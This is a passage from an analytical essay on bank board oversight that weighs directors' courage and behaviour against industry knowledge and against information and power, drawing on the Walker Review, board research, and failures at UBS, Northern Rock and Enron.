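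Much of a non-executive's work also calls for skills that aren't specific to any industry. Walker's list of these included judging the executive team and telling the big issues from the lesser ones that crowd them out. He thought such skills mattered most when a dominant and so far successful chief executive wanted to grow aggressively or buy another company. But he added that judging executives takes a sound knowledge of the institution and how it is managed. A director can gain that knowledge without a banking career, but would probably have to learn a fair amount about banking.

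A company can fill gaps in directors' knowledge through training or advisers. Walker recommended regular briefings on the business, dedicated support for non-executives who want separate advice, and outside input for the committee that oversees risk. But advisers cannot replace a director's own courage, and boards may even screen out candidates who have it. The financier Ken Langone told Sonnenfeld about a company that expected new directors to say nothing for their first 12 months. One candidate, a widely admired chief executive, offered to come back in a year and did not get the seat. Sonnenfeld also thought recruiters who ask whether a candidate is a "team player" often want to know whether the candidate makes trouble.

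The boldest claim is that expertise can do harm. Directors who spent their careers in the same industry as the managers probably learned the same rules of thumb, so the same things will seem normal to them. Fast growth in property lending, for example, looks less alarming to someone who has always seen it make money.

Almandoz and Tilcsik, in *When experts become liabilities* (2016), studied local banks in the United States. They predicted that a higher proportion of directors whose main professional experience was in banking would make a bank more likely to fail when fast growth or hard-to-predict markets made decisions very uncertain. IESE (2016), Almandoz's business school, reports that the data covered more than 1,300 banks over 17 years, and that banks were more likely to fail when banking experts dominated the board. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010) found that financial expertise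 on the boards of US financial institutions was associated with worse share returns during the crisis.

Almandoz and Tilcsik studied the proportion of experts on bank boards, so their findings don't support excluding bankers altogether. IESE suggests that a bank should probably have at least a couple of senior bankers on its board. Almandoz contrasts a board where five of the ten directors are experts with one that has only two, and describes the work as one of the first studies of how expertise can backfire. Banks with risky plans may have recruited more bankers to carry them out, which would produce some of the same pattern.

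Experts on a board can also make other directors less likely to speak up. Sonnenfeld thought that Enron's directors had deferred to their financially sophisticated colleagues, and Walker suspected that something similar had happened at banks.

### The annex to the Walker Review

The Institute of Chartered Secretaries and Administrators made a version of this argument to Walker during his review, telling him in June 2009 that the lack of guidance on boardroom behaviour was a structural weakness. *UK: Boardroom Behaviours report published by ICSA* (Corporate Law and Governance, 2009) records that the institute thought the crisis might have done less damage if such guidance had existed and directors had followed it.

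The fullest statement of this case is Annex 4 of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, a summary of board psychology. The Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London social research body, and the consultancy Crelos prepared it for Walker. Bvalco's *Introducing our Behavioural capabilities and traits of high performing boards series* names Alison Gill and the Tavistock Institute's Mannie Sher as its authors.

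Gill and Sher write that leadership behaviour is "considerably more predictive of success in complex roles", and that those choosing directors should therefore give it more weight than industry experience. They want independent assessors to evaluate the chairman, every other director and the board as a whole, at appointment and then every year. The assessment would cover knowledge, experience, motivation and intellect as well as behaviour. The assessors would interview people closely about past events and give them psychometric, reasoning and work-based tests.

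They also think directors can learn to behave better. They separate behaviours, which people can learn, from traits, which are innate. A good chairman has seven kinds of behaviour:

- integrating the board's thinking
- listening with empathy and promoting openness
- drawing the right people into a discussion
- developing others
- communicating complex messages briefly
- collaborating across boundaries
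- improving continuously

Challenge is not on the list, and courage appears elsewhere, among the traits, which Gill and Sher consider less important to leadership than the ability to learn quickly and help others develop. This fits poorly with the argument that courage is the scarce quality. If people can learn to challenge, a company can teach it much as it teaches banking. But training will do less if courage is innate, and the case for selecting brave directors will be stronger.

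Walker did not go as far as his advisers. He was willing to put leadership ahead of industry experience only for the chairman, and with conditions, whereas Gill and Sher apply their ranking to every director. He proposed that the regulator interview candidates for the boards of the largest banks more rigorously, but he wanted people who had held senior posts in the industry to do the questioning and did not ask for psychologists. He drew on the annex when he discussed board size, groupthink and committees, but did not adopt the ranking or the yearly psychological assessment.

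### The evidence behind the annex

Gill and Sher list 17 references and say they also drew on their own research, but they give no citation for their central recommendation, that behaviour should outweigh industry experience. They later write that behaviour and motivation are the best predictors of performance in leadership roles in complex organisations. Their only source for this is a 2009 guideline on due diligence, which Gill co-wrote for the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. The guideline may give good advice, but readers would need a study that measured both behaviour and experience to see how the two compare.

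Their claim that everyone is open to social influence has better support. They cite Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Most continued to the highest setting. This is relevant to a director facing a commanding chief executive, but Milgram's volunteers had one session with a stranger, whereas directors work with colleagues over months and have legal duties. Milgram also did not test whether knowing more about a subject helps people resist, so the experiment does not show that behaviour matters more than knowledge. They also cite a 2007 broadcast interview with Philip Zimbardo, the psychologist who ran the Stanford prison experiment, which other researchers have since heavily criticised.

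Gill and Sher describe this susceptibility as "hard-wired into all of us". If they are right, choosing directors with stronger characters can have only a limited effect, and how the chairman runs the meeting matters more.

They give precise ranges of 8 to 12 people for a board and 5 to 9 for a committee, and write that psychological research shows smaller boards are more effective. One reason they give is that the human brain limits how many stable relationships a person can maintain. They cite Robin Dunbar's 1993 paper on brain size and group size, but Dunbar's estimate for humans was about 150 people, which doesn't rule out a board of 16. They also cite Irving Janis's 1972 book on groupthink and argue that the danger grows with board size. Janis studied how close-knit groups of advisers had led American presidents into foreign policy disasters. He attributed the danger to cohesion, which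 may be greater on a board small enough for everyone to know each other well.

A smaller board may still be a good idea. ACCA, an accountancy body, reports that companies with fewer than eight directors take less financial risk, although eight is the bottom of the annex's range. Sonnenfeld, who also thinks behaviour decides how well a board works, found large and small boards at both admired and struggling companies.

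At least five of the references come from psychoanalytic work on groups, which Gill and Sher use to explain how boards treat their specialist committees. A board that is uncomfortable with its ignorance of risk may deny the problem and leave risk to the specialists. It may then project its mistrust onto them and reject their advice. Directors may well recognise the pattern, but the theory is hard to test because it can explain both boards that defer to their risk committees and boards that ignore them. The example also begins with directors who do not understand risk, and a board that understood risk better would have less to deny.

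Both authors work in board assessment. Gill is chief executive of Bvalco, which evaluates boards. On the day Walker published, the Tavistock Institute (2009) announced the annex and invited readers interested in its board evaluation work to contact Sher. People who assess boards see more of them than most academics do, so their experience deserves some weight. But they were recommending that every bank pay for more of the kind of service they provide, and they cited no independent study to support their central claim.

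### Boards as working groups

Academics had been developing a more careful version of this argument for a decade. Forbes and Milliken (1999), in *Cognition and corporate governance*, treated the board as a decision-making group and proposed that three things make it work well. Effort norms are the directors' shared expectations about how hard each will prepare and take part. Cognitive conflict is disagreement about the substance of a decision. The use of knowledge and skills is how far the board applies what its members know. In this model, behaviour and knowledge complement each other, because a board gains little from an expert whom nobody consults.

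In *Not the usual suspects*, Finkelstein and Mooney (2003) drew on interviews with directors to argue that reformers had focused on the wrong features of boards. The "usual suspects" were the number of outsiders, directors' shareholdings, board size, and whether one person was both chairman and chief executive. They wrote that none of these had produced strong research results or better governance in practice.

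Sonnenfeld reached a similar conclusion by comparing the most and least admired companies in *Fortune* magazine's 2001 ranking. Directors in both groups attended meetings about equally often and had the training to analyse complex finances. He concluded that the key "isn't structural, it's social". On a good board, directors respect and trust one another enough to share difficult information, which lets them challenge each other's conclusions sensibly. But the comparison shows only that attendance and training did not distinguish the two groups. Sonnenfeld had no comparable measure of trust or dissent for each group, and directors of a successful company are likely to remember their arguments as healthy.

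Sonnenfeld's best examples of dissent also involve people who knew the subject. Medtronic, a maker of medical devices, dropped its plan to buy the drug delivery company Alza after a director from the pharmaceutical industry held out against it, arguing that Medtronic knew nothing about the field. Walter Hewlett, who opposed Hewlett-Packard's merger with Compaq, had what Sonnenfeld called a deep understanding of the computer business.

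Heemskerk (2019), in *Promising avenue or dead end street*, pooled 17 studies that tested parts of Forbes and Milliken's model, mostly by asking chief executives, chairs or other directors about their own boards. The table gives the average correlations with how well the board did its job, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| | Overall performance | Monitoring managers |
|---|---|---|
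| Effort norms | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Use of knowledge and skills | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Cognitive conflict | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Cognitive conflict is the closest of the three to constructive challenge, but it has the weakest support. For monitoring, the strongest relationship is with the use of knowledge. The average for conflict combines very different measures. Conflict had almost no relationship with performance (0.01) when researchers counted how often directors clashed, but a fairly strong one (0.37) when they asked whether directors reasoned differently. Boards seem to benefit from different ways of thinking but not from frequent arguments. Some of the questions were also poor. One survey measured conflict partly by asking whether a good director "doesn't wait too long to resign". Researchers also rarely separated arguments among non-executives from arguments between non-executives and managers,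 although constructive challenge mostly means the latter.

These are correlations between opinions. A respondent who likes the board may rate everything about it highly, and a board that is doing well may find it easier to work hard. McNulty, Florackis and Ormrod (2013), in *Boards of Directors and Financial Risk during the Credit Crisis*, partly avoided this problem by comparing what the chairs of 141 companies reported about their boards with the companies' finances in 2008 and 2009. Financial risk was lower where non-executives had high effort norms. Heemskerk calculated that the correlation with lower risk was 0.22 for effort, 0.20 for cognitive conflict and roughly zero for the use of knowledge. This is some of the better evidence for the behavioural view, though the correlations are modest and low risk does not necessarily mean good oversight.

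Recent work makes a more moderate claim than the annex. In *Board Behavioural Dynamics*, a handbook from researchers at Exeter and Henley business schools, Leavy and Sealy (2025) argue that a board's effectiveness depends equally on how its members act together and how they handle decisions. They analysed the annual reports of 50 large UK-listed companies and checked their findings in 14 workshops and a public consultation. They identified six processes that shape how a board works together: appointing directors, training them, evaluating the board, planning succession, designing the board's make-up, and reappointing directors. For each process, they described a basic, an intermediate and an extensive approach.

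This gives company secretaries something practical to work with. But Leavy and Sealy describe what boards report and what practitioners recognise. They did not test whether companies with more extensive processes make better decisions. In the extensive approach, a board weighs interpersonal relationships alongside skills when appointing directors. Depending on who is choosing, this could lead the board to appoint someone who is good at challenging colleagues, or to reject anyone likely to challenge them.

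### Several traits under one name

People who want to put behaviour first have different behaviours in mind. Walker worried most about directors who would not question executives. Gill and Sher describe a chairman who listens, includes people and brings their ideas together. Sonnenfeld admires contentious directors, and the evidence from McNulty and colleagues is strongest for effort. A director can easily have one of these qualities without the others, and one who diligently reads every page may still avoid conflict.

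The qualities can also conflict. Someone who is good at bringing a group together may do it before the director with doubts has finished speaking. A bank that followed the annex and scored candidates on leadership behaviour could end up with a hard-working, considerate and persuasive board that never turned down a proposal.

It is also unclear whether readiness to challenge is a fixed trait. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes directors with highly specialised expertise, in fields such as AI and cybersecurity, who become passive when the discussion moves outside their subject. An assessor might judge such a director courageous during a debate on computer systems, but not when the board discusses an acquisition later in the same meeting.

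## The case for putting knowledge first

A director who goes quiet when the discussion leaves their own subject may not understand the new one. People who put knowledge first think that much apparent timidity on boards is ignorance, and that a company should choose directors who understand its business before considering their temperament.

To challenge a proposal, a director has to notice that something in it might be wrong, turn that suspicion into a question, and judge whether the managers have answered it or answered an easier one. A director who does not understand the business can fail at any of these steps, and Walker noted that even framing a question can be hard. Such a director can still ask about process, such as whether the auditors are content or the lawyers have approved the contract. These questions require no knowledge of banking, and managers can nearly always say yes. Ignorance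 could therefore explain why Walker found directors checking the process but not the substance, even if none of them feared the chief executive.

On this view, courage without knowledge may even make things worse. A bold director who does not understand the business will often challenge the wrong things, and Higgs's researchers found that ill-informed interventions make executives defensive.

### Where knowledge matters most

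Walker thought some boards needed industry experts more than others. In *A review of corporate governance in UK banks*, he compared banks with drug, defence, energy and retail companies. When a drug company starts a research programme, its board decides how much to spend and can control the spending over several years. If the programme fails, the shareholders and perhaps some large lenders lose money. A bank's board has much less control, because market movements can quickly change how much the bank stands to lose, and the public may bear much of the cost if the bank fails. Executives monitor these risks daily, but Walker thought the whole board had to follow them far more closely than other boards do. The need for expertise also grows with how much risk the bank wants to take and how complex its trades are.

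The same reasoning could apply to any business that is complicated, changes fast and can harm outsiders, including the development of advanced AI. Walker probably distinguished banking from other industries too sharply. Five months after he published his review, an explosion on an oil rig working for BP killed 11 people and polluted the Gulf of Mexico.

Walker accepted several kinds of financial experience, such as working in a similar business, running the finances of a company in another industry, or managing large risks at a global company. He wanted directors with this experience to concentrate on big issues, such as how badly trouble in one part of the bank would hurt the whole group. He also warned that financial products change so fast that even experts need regular training.

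A few months earlier, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee had concluded in *Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2009) that non-executives need senior experience and a grasp of what the bank does and the risks it takes, as well as "the personal qualities to obtain clear and full answers from management". A director needs persistence to get a full answer and enough understanding of the business to tell whether it is full.

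The committee's witnesses disagreed about what bank boards had lacked. Peter Hahn of Cass Business School blamed a lack of expertise. He said few banks had any non-executives with banking experience, which he called "inexcusable and a legacy of another age". Peter Montagnon of the Association of British Insurers agreed that directors need expertise, but said it would not help unless they also had the character to sometimes say no to management.

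Sir Callum McCarthy, a former chairman of the Financial Services Authority, gave the committee a counterexample. At Northern Rock, the mortgage bank that suffered a run in 2007, the chair of the assets and liabilities committee had a long and distinguished career in commercial banking. McCarthy had led the regulator that supervised Northern Rock, so he had a reason to stress how good its board looked. But the example shows that an impressive banking career does not guarantee effective oversight.

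A defender of the knowledge view could reply that these directors knew ordinary commercial banking but not the risks of Northern Rock's heavy borrowing from financial markets. That may be right, but after a bank has failed, anyone can find something its directors did not know. The knowledge view is more useful if its defenders specify in advance what directors need to understand.

Directors also learn on the job. The committee worried that if non-executives left too soon, nobody on the board would have enough experience to warn the others during a boom. Adrian Coles of the Building Societies Association suggested terms of nine to 12 years, which conflicts with the nine-year limit in the UK Code's test of formal independence.

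### A question about value at risk

Banks often summarise the risk of their trading in a figure called value at risk. If managers tell the board that the bank's 99% one-day value at risk is £10 million, they mean that they expect the bank to lose no more than £10 million on 99 trading days out of 100. Over a year of 250 trading days, losses should exceed that amount on about 2.5 days.

The figure does not show how large those losses might be. Two banks could both report £10 million, even if one would lose £12 million on a very bad day and the other £500 million. Any director who has heard the definition can ask how much the bank could lose on such a day.

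It takes more knowledge to ask whether the data include a fall in house prices. Banks often calculate value at risk by taking the market's daily movements over the past few years, working out what each would do to the bank's current holdings, and ranking the results. With 500 days of data, the 99% figure is roughly the fifth-worst loss. If house prices rose throughout that period, the calculation leaves out the effect of a fall, even if the bank owns a huge amount of mortgage debt. To think of the question, a director needs to know roughly how the bank produces the figure and that its holdings depend on house prices.

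The director also needs to understand the answer. Managers could truthfully reply that losses exceeded £10 million only twice last year, just as the model predicted. This could falsely reassure the director, because it shows only that the model worked in a year when house prices did not fall.

UBS, the Swiss bank, had a similar but much larger problem. It wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, mostly on assets linked to the American housing market. According to Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the bank had used five years of "relatively positive growth" as the basis for its value at risk and its stress tests, which estimate losses in bad conditions.

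The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes further gaps in UBS's risk reporting. The bank held about $50 billion of what bankers considered the safest slices of bundled mortgage-related debt, rated AAA, the top grade. It assumed that these holdings added nothing to its value at risk, so important risk reports left them out. Totals sent to senior managers also excluded anything the bank counted as hedged, meaning protected against loss, even though some hedges covered only the first 2 to 4 per cent of losses.

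A director who asked whether the bank had hedged its mortgage holdings could therefore have been told yes, which would have been true but misleading. It would have been better to ask how much of a loss the hedges covered, but only a director who knew that hedges can be partial would have thought to ask that. The commission concluded that UBS's governing bodies had not sufficiently challenged the stress scenarios. The bank had also rejected more severe assumptions as unrealistic.

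But UBS also complicates the argument for putting knowledge first. The specialists who traded, valued and checked these holdings misjudged them too, and the commission thought almost every other bank in the market had made the same mistakes. A director with an ordinary banking career might well have trusted the AAA ratings as much as the specialists did. Still, some competitors started reducing their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, so it was possible to see the danger. Directors need enough knowledge to ask what a risk figure leaves out, but a career in banking does not guarantee that they will ask.

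### Outside directors and the cost of information

*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) provides some of the best statistical evidence on how much directors' understanding matters. Duchin and his colleagues tested whether the value of outside directors depends on how hard it is to learn about the company.

The effect of outside directors is hard to measure because a company in trouble may appoint more of them, which would make them look like the cause. Duchin and colleagues avoided this problem by using changes in American rules. Between 1999 and 2003, stock exchange rules and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron's collapse, required listed companies to have fully independent audit committees and then a majority of independent directors. Some companies already complied and others had to change their boards, so the researchers compared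 how the two groups' performance changed between 2000 and 2005. In their 2007 draft, also called *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, they drew on data from 2,897 companies and found that 36 per cent of the sample did not meet the audit committee rule in 2000.

They used stock market analysts' earnings forecasts to estimate how hard each company was for outsiders to understand. A company was rated harder to understand if fewer analysts forecast its earnings, their forecasts differed more, and the average forecast was further from the actual result.

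Across all companies, adding outside directors had no significant effect on performance. But this average hid opposite effects at different companies. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, reports what happened when the percentage of independent directors rose by 10 per cent:

| | Quarter of companies with the lowest information costs | Quarter with the highest |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
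| Tobin's Q (market value compared with the value of the assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

If the 10 per cent means ten percentage points, it is one seat on a board of ten. Changing one director seems unlikely to typically cut Tobin's Q by almost 16 per cent, so the direction of these effects is more credible than their size.

The draft explains the pattern with a simple model. Outside directors are better at protecting shareholders from self-interested managers, but they know less about the company. As the cost of information rises, an outsider-controlled board loses value faster than an insider-controlled one. The company does better with outsiders in control when the cost is below some critical level, and with insiders when it is above that level. A chief executive who likes a friendly board may keep insiders in control even when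 the cost is low, and then a rule requiring more outsiders helps. At a company that is very hard to understand, the same rule replaces directors who know the business with outsiders who lack that knowledge.

This supports the view that formal independence is not enough. It is weaker evidence for the value of technical knowledge. Outsiders may struggle to understand a company because the business is complicated or because its managers disclose very little. Expertise could help a director with the first problem but might not help with the second. Tung also points out that directors can get much more information than analysts, so analysts' mistakes are only a rough guide to what a board can find out.

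Duchin and colleagues also tested whether directors' expertise affected performance. They looked at financial expertise, academic positions, and executive or consulting work elsewhere, and found no statistically significant effect. This result is uncomfortable for people who put knowledge first. They can fairly answer that a general credential is different from understanding a particular business, since an expert in finance may know little about making drugs. But this also means that the study did not measure the kind of knowledge they care about most.

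However, Armstrong, Core and Guay later found, in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, that companies can change how transparent they are to suit what a particular board needs to know. Companies therefore partly control how hard it is for directors to get information, and new outside directors may lead managers to disclose more.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) describes another test, which mainly supported the view that boards already suited their companies before the rules changed. This fits the harm Duchin and colleagues found at companies that were hard to understand, but not the gains they found at those that were easy to understand. According to the post, some companies reclassified directors, and chief executives can find ways to limit unwanted changes. An official increase in independent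 directors may therefore overstate how much a board changed.

### Borrowed knowledge

People who put behaviour first reply that a board can acquire the knowledge it lacks. John Varley, then chief executive of Barclays, told the House of Lords committee that all new non-executives there, with or without banking experience, were "schooled in a way that enables them to challenge". He said that the bank's risk committee, made up entirely of non-executives, had called for a review of the bank's exposure to risky American mortgages at the end of 2006, and that Barclays had reduced the exposure in early 2007. Varley was defending his own bank, and although his example is specific, it does not show whether the directors who asked for the review had learned about banking at Barclays or already knew it.

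Walker reported that some boards assigned each new non-executive director a senior executive as a mentor. This is a quick way to learn how a bank works, but the director learns it from someone whose proposals the board will later have to test. A mentor who believes that AAA securities are safe will probably teach the director to believe it too.

Staff who work for the non-executives would reduce this dependence on managers. In *Banking Supervision and Regulation*, the committee recommended that larger financial companies consider giving non-executives a permanent support staff. It recognised that doing so might damage the unitary board and that smaller companies could not afford it. It also thought a formal arrangement for outside advice would help, because directors who asked for advice would then be less likely to seem to undermine the executives.

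Walker preferred to put the support inside the company, for example in the company secretary's office. He thought regular use of outside advisers would be no more dependable and could cause "needless friction" with executives. He made an exception for risk, where an outsider could check whether the bank's stress tests covered a wide enough range of unlikely disasters. One chairman told him that such an adviser was valuable partly for giving the risk committee more to worry about.

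Directors who borrow knowledge from advisers still have to decide when they need advice, what to ask and whether to believe the answer. Walker wrote that a board cannot delegate its concerns about risk to an outside adviser, however good the advice. A careful director can make some of the necessary checks, such as asking about conflicts of interest, without technical knowledge. Walker warned about investment bankers who receive their full fee only if a takeover goes ahead, and wanted the board to decide whether the deal made sense before the bankers started work on carrying it out. Paul Moore and Peter Hamilton, who wrote to Walker, said that a bank should not take advice on risk from the firm that audits its accounts.

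It is harder to judge whether an adviser is right when the adviser has no obvious conflict of interest. UBS relied on the expertise of rating agencies. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission explained that an AAA rating on these mortgage securities did not mean the same as an AAA rating on a government bond. Other investors were supposed to absorb the first losses, but that protection could disappear suddenly in a falling market. The rating agencies had not accounted for this.

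UBS's internal auditors had mentioned the problem at a meeting of a senior risk committee, and investigators found no evidence that anyone followed it up. The committee did ask for a detailed analysis of whether the investment bank faced similar risks, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. People with the authority to act had the right information, but they do not seem to have understood how urgent it was.

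Advisers can also disagree. UBS's research analysts published plenty of information suggesting that the market for risky mortgages was getting worse, while the business's managers stayed optimistic. Even the analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so a board that heard both sides would have had to decide which to believe and then identify that danger itself.

Directors need less knowledge to judge advice than to produce it, so a board may need only a few members who can follow the technical argument. But the other directors may then defer to those few, as Sonnenfeld thought had happened at Enron. Some banks may also be too complicated for anyone to understand fully, and Montagnon told the committee that such a bank becomes "ungovernable and unregulatable". Hahn proposed that regulators supervise a bank more closely and require it to hold more capital if its board lacks financial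 expertise. With more capital, shareholders would bear more of the losses if the directors missed something, but the directors would not ask better questions as a result.

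## The case that information and power decide

On the third view of board oversight, information and power matter most. Even a brave and expert director depends on managers for answers and on fellow directors for the votes to respond. Such a director achieves little if management controls what the board sees, or if the board cannot act on its doubts.

Enron and UBS partly fit this view. Enron's directors never heard that Sherron Watkins had raised questions about the company's finances, and important risk reports at UBS left out about $50 billion of mortgage-related debt. Courage alone would not have helped a director challenge something missing from the papers, though an expert might have noticed the gap.

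Walker noted that a chief executive who is almost the only executive on the board can control what the other directors hear. This risk is greater in the United States, Canada and Australia, where boards typically include fewer executives than in Britain. The problem gets worse if the chief executive is so entrenched that the other executives do not argue either. But Walker did not recommend a particular balance of executives and non-executives, because disasters had occurred under boards of every composition.

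### Why a tougher board may learn less

Appointing tougher directors seems an obvious response, but managers may react by telling them less. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In outline, it works like this:

1. Shareholders choose a board, which can be more or less independent of the chief executive.
2. The chief executive knows things about the company that the board does not, and decides whether to share them.
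3. The board uses whatever it knows both to advise the chief executive and to monitor them. Better information improves the advice, but it also leads the board to monitor more intensively.
4. The board may then step in and impose its own choice. If it does not, the chief executive decides, with the benefit of the board's advice.

The chief executive wants the advice, because it makes the company more successful, but does not want the interference. In a simplified version of the model, the chief executive shares information if

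A > (p₁ − p₀) × C

where A is what the advice is worth to the chief executive, C is what it costs them to lose control of a decision, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances that the board interferes with and without the information.

Suppose a chief executive values the board's advice at 10 and keeping control at 50. If sharing information with a friendly board raises the chance of interference from 5% to 15%, the expected loss is 5, so the chief executive shares it. If sharing it with a tougher board raises the chance from 10% to 40%, the expected loss is 15, so the chief executive withholds it. The friendly board therefore interferes more often than the tougher one, 15% of the time rather than 10%, because it knows more. It also gives better advice.

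Shareholders may therefore do better with a board that is fairly friendly to management. In this example, the friendly board overrules the chief executive more often than the tough board does.

The model may also help explain why Walker found that supervisory boards in two-tier systems get worse information than unitary boards. A chief executive who shares information with a board that only monitors gets no advice in return.

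These conclusions depend on the chief executive valuing the board's advice. Walker thought that even a strong chief executive may see challenge as a waste of time, and one who expects nothing useful from the board has no reason to confide in it, however friendly it is. The model also assumes that the board cannot easily get the information elsewhere, and that shareholders choose the board in their own interests. But many chief executives have some say in who joins the board, and one who picks friends as directors may want less monitoring and have no interest in better advice.

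### Do chief executives tell friendly boards more?

Researchers cannot easily observe what a chief executive withholds, so they have mostly tested the theory indirectly. *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* (Adams, 2009) came closest to a direct test, with a survey of the directors and chief executives of Sweden's listed companies. The 502 directors who replied rated statements about their work from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

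Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed and were more likely to have a view on a recent strategic decision and to voice it. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors participated less in the discussion and felt that the chief executive valued their contributions less. The 126 chief executives and deputies who replied also valued directors' contributions more if they often asked them for advice, and less if they thought the board spent most of its time evaluating management.

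This fits the theory, but the survey measured only what people believed. Directors gave an average score of 4.8 to the statement that they had received enough information, but those whose chief executive had successfully hidden something from them would probably have agreed too. Chief executives may also seek advice from the directors who already know most. The prediction that monitors learn less had narrower support, because the significant result concerned directors who worked in the company's own industry. Directors who were friends with the chief executive gave more advice but did not report significantly less monitoring, so friendship may reduce oversight less than the theory suggests.

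Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2010), in *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring*, studied large and medium-sized American companies from 1998 to 2006. They called a board monitoring-intensive if most of its independent directors sat on at least two of the audit, pay and nominating committees. These boards were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, and their companies had less excess pay and more reliable earnings figures. But the companies also made worse acquisitions, innovated less and had a lower market value relative to their assets. These drawbacks were greater at companies that needed more advice.

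The trade-off between monitoring and advice therefore seems real, though withheld information need not be the cause. Directors who sit on several committees may have less time for strategy. Faleye and colleagues suggest another explanation, that chief executives who don't feel supported choose safer projects. That caution might have been good for a bank before the financial crisis.

The best evidence against the theory comes from American companies that had to appoint more independent directors after the stock exchanges changed their rules in 2003. If chief executives hide information from independent boards, these companies should have become more secretive. Instead, Armstrong and colleagues found that a typical increase of 18 percentage points in the share of independent directors reduced a measure of information asymmetry by about 6%. They derived this measure from the gap between the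 prices at which traders buy and sell a company's shares, which widens when some investors know more than others. Companies also published forecasts more often, but the forecasts became less precise where managers were probably entrenched. This suggests independent directors can get more information from an ordinary chief executive than from a powerful one, although the study measured what companies told the public, not their boards.

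Chief executives can also respond to a more independent board by surrounding themselves with allies. Kim and Lu (2018), in *Executive Suite Independence*, found that chief executives at the affected companies became more closely connected to their top executives after the same rule change, through appointments and existing social ties. This did not happen where the chief executive gained social ties to the independent directors instead. Wintoki and Xi (2019) found that, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies replaced insiders on their boards with outside directors who had social or other ties to executives. A board can therefore become formally more independent while the people most able to warn it become more loyal to the chief executive.

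Loyalty to the chief executive can be dangerous. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, found that fraud was more likely, and detection less likely, where the chief executive had appointed more of the top executives and directors. Boards were also less likely to dismiss these chief executives when the fraud was discovered. A friendly board offers less protection against a dishonest chief executive, even though an honest one may tell it more about strategy.

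### Getting information past the chief executive

Directors have less need to be friendly if they can find things out for themselves. *Biased Boards* (2024), a more recent model, predicts that boards will be friendlier where the chief executive knows much more than the directors, and less friendly where directors can get information easily. Three of Walker's recommendations would make information easier for directors to get, although he did not put it this way.

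Recommendation 2 of *A review of corporate governance in UK banks* calls for dedicated support for non-executives. Some people Walker consulted feared that this would create a rival to the company secretary's office. He replied that each board could decide how to organise the support, as long as it existed, and he was happy for the secretary's office to provide it. This arrangement avoids the rivalry, but it helps directors less if the secretary also depends on the chief executive's goodwill.

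Recommendation 24 concerns the chief risk officer, the executive in charge of monitoring risk across the whole bank. This person is often the best placed to tell the board that a profitable business has become dangerous, and the chief executive may be the last person who wants to hear it. Walker proposed several protections:

- The risk officer should be completely independent of the individual business units.
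- The risk officer should report to the board risk committee as well as to the chief executive or finance chief, and should have direct access to the committee's chairman.
- Nobody should be able to remove the risk officer without the board's prior agreement.
- The chairman of the board or of its pay committee should approve the risk officer's pay.

He also wanted the risk officer to be able to veto a new product or transaction that would take the bank beyond the risk its board had accepted. The officer could then stop some bad decisions before they reached the board.

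These protections reduce the chief executive's control over the risk officer but do not end it, because the officer may still report to the chief executive and rely on them for staff and influence. Paul Moore and Peter Hamilton proposed that the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit should instead report to a new non-executive responsible for "Oversight, Assurance and Ethics", and that all of them should meet the regulator at least four times a year. Walker thought this proposal reflected experience of very specific circumstances. In his view, a risk officer whose concerns the executives ignored should go to the chairman of the risk committee or of the board, and approach the regulator alone only if those chairmen were inattentive too. His solution is simpler, but it works only if the risk officer is willing to bypass the chief executive and the chairman is willing to listen.

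Under Recommendation 25, the board risk committee should consider seeking advice from outside the bank. This wording is fairly weak. The insurer Aviva wanted the committee to decide case by case, and others worried that constant second-guessing would undermine the risk officer's relationship with the committee. Walker accepted that the best advice would often come from inside the bank, as long as the risk staff could speak independently of the executives. Outside advice is therefore most valuable where the protections in Recommendation 24 have failed, but directors at such a bank may not realise they need it.

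Directors also need information in a form they can use. Walker warned against "a sequence of impenetrable slides" and thought a risk officer who couldn't summarize the essentials was probably the wrong person for the job. He also saw some merit in letting the risk committee meet without the "sometimes dominating presence" of the chief executive.

### The power to say no

A board that knows about a problem must still be able to act on it. The directors of a British company normally have the legal power to reject a proposal or remove the chief executive from the job, but they may have no successor ready, or may fear that investors and senior staff will side with the chief executive, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. They may also see a proposal so late that rejecting it would embarrass the company.

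The evidence on how power affects oversight is mixed. In the Swedish survey, directors who thought the board usually made the final strategic decisions were more likely to see themselves as advisers and less likely to see themselves as monitors. Adams took this as support for the idea that directors in control may hold back from monitoring so that they keep receiving information. But directors may have less need to watch a chief executive who already brings the important decisions to them.

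Walker left it to the chairman, with the board's support, to remove a chief executive whom nobody could challenge. But if the chairman and chief executive are too close, the other non-executives can become isolated.

Recommendation 11 gives the senior independent director a way to intervene. Until then, people had mostly seen this director as someone large shareholders could call when they could not usefully talk to the chairman. Walker wanted the director, besides acting as a go-between, to evaluate the chairman and to step in if the board was working badly and the chairman could not or would not fix it. One chairman described this director as someone you need but "hope you never have to use".

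The senior independent director has little formal power, with one vote like every other director. The role mainly helps unhappy directors to discover that they agree with each other and to approach shareholders. A shareholder threat to vote against the chairman may carry more weight than anything a single director can say in a meeting. Walker also recommended that the chairman of a bank stand for election every year, to underline the importance of the position and give the chairman an incentive to do it well. He expected annual elections to encourage communication with shareholders more than hostile votes.

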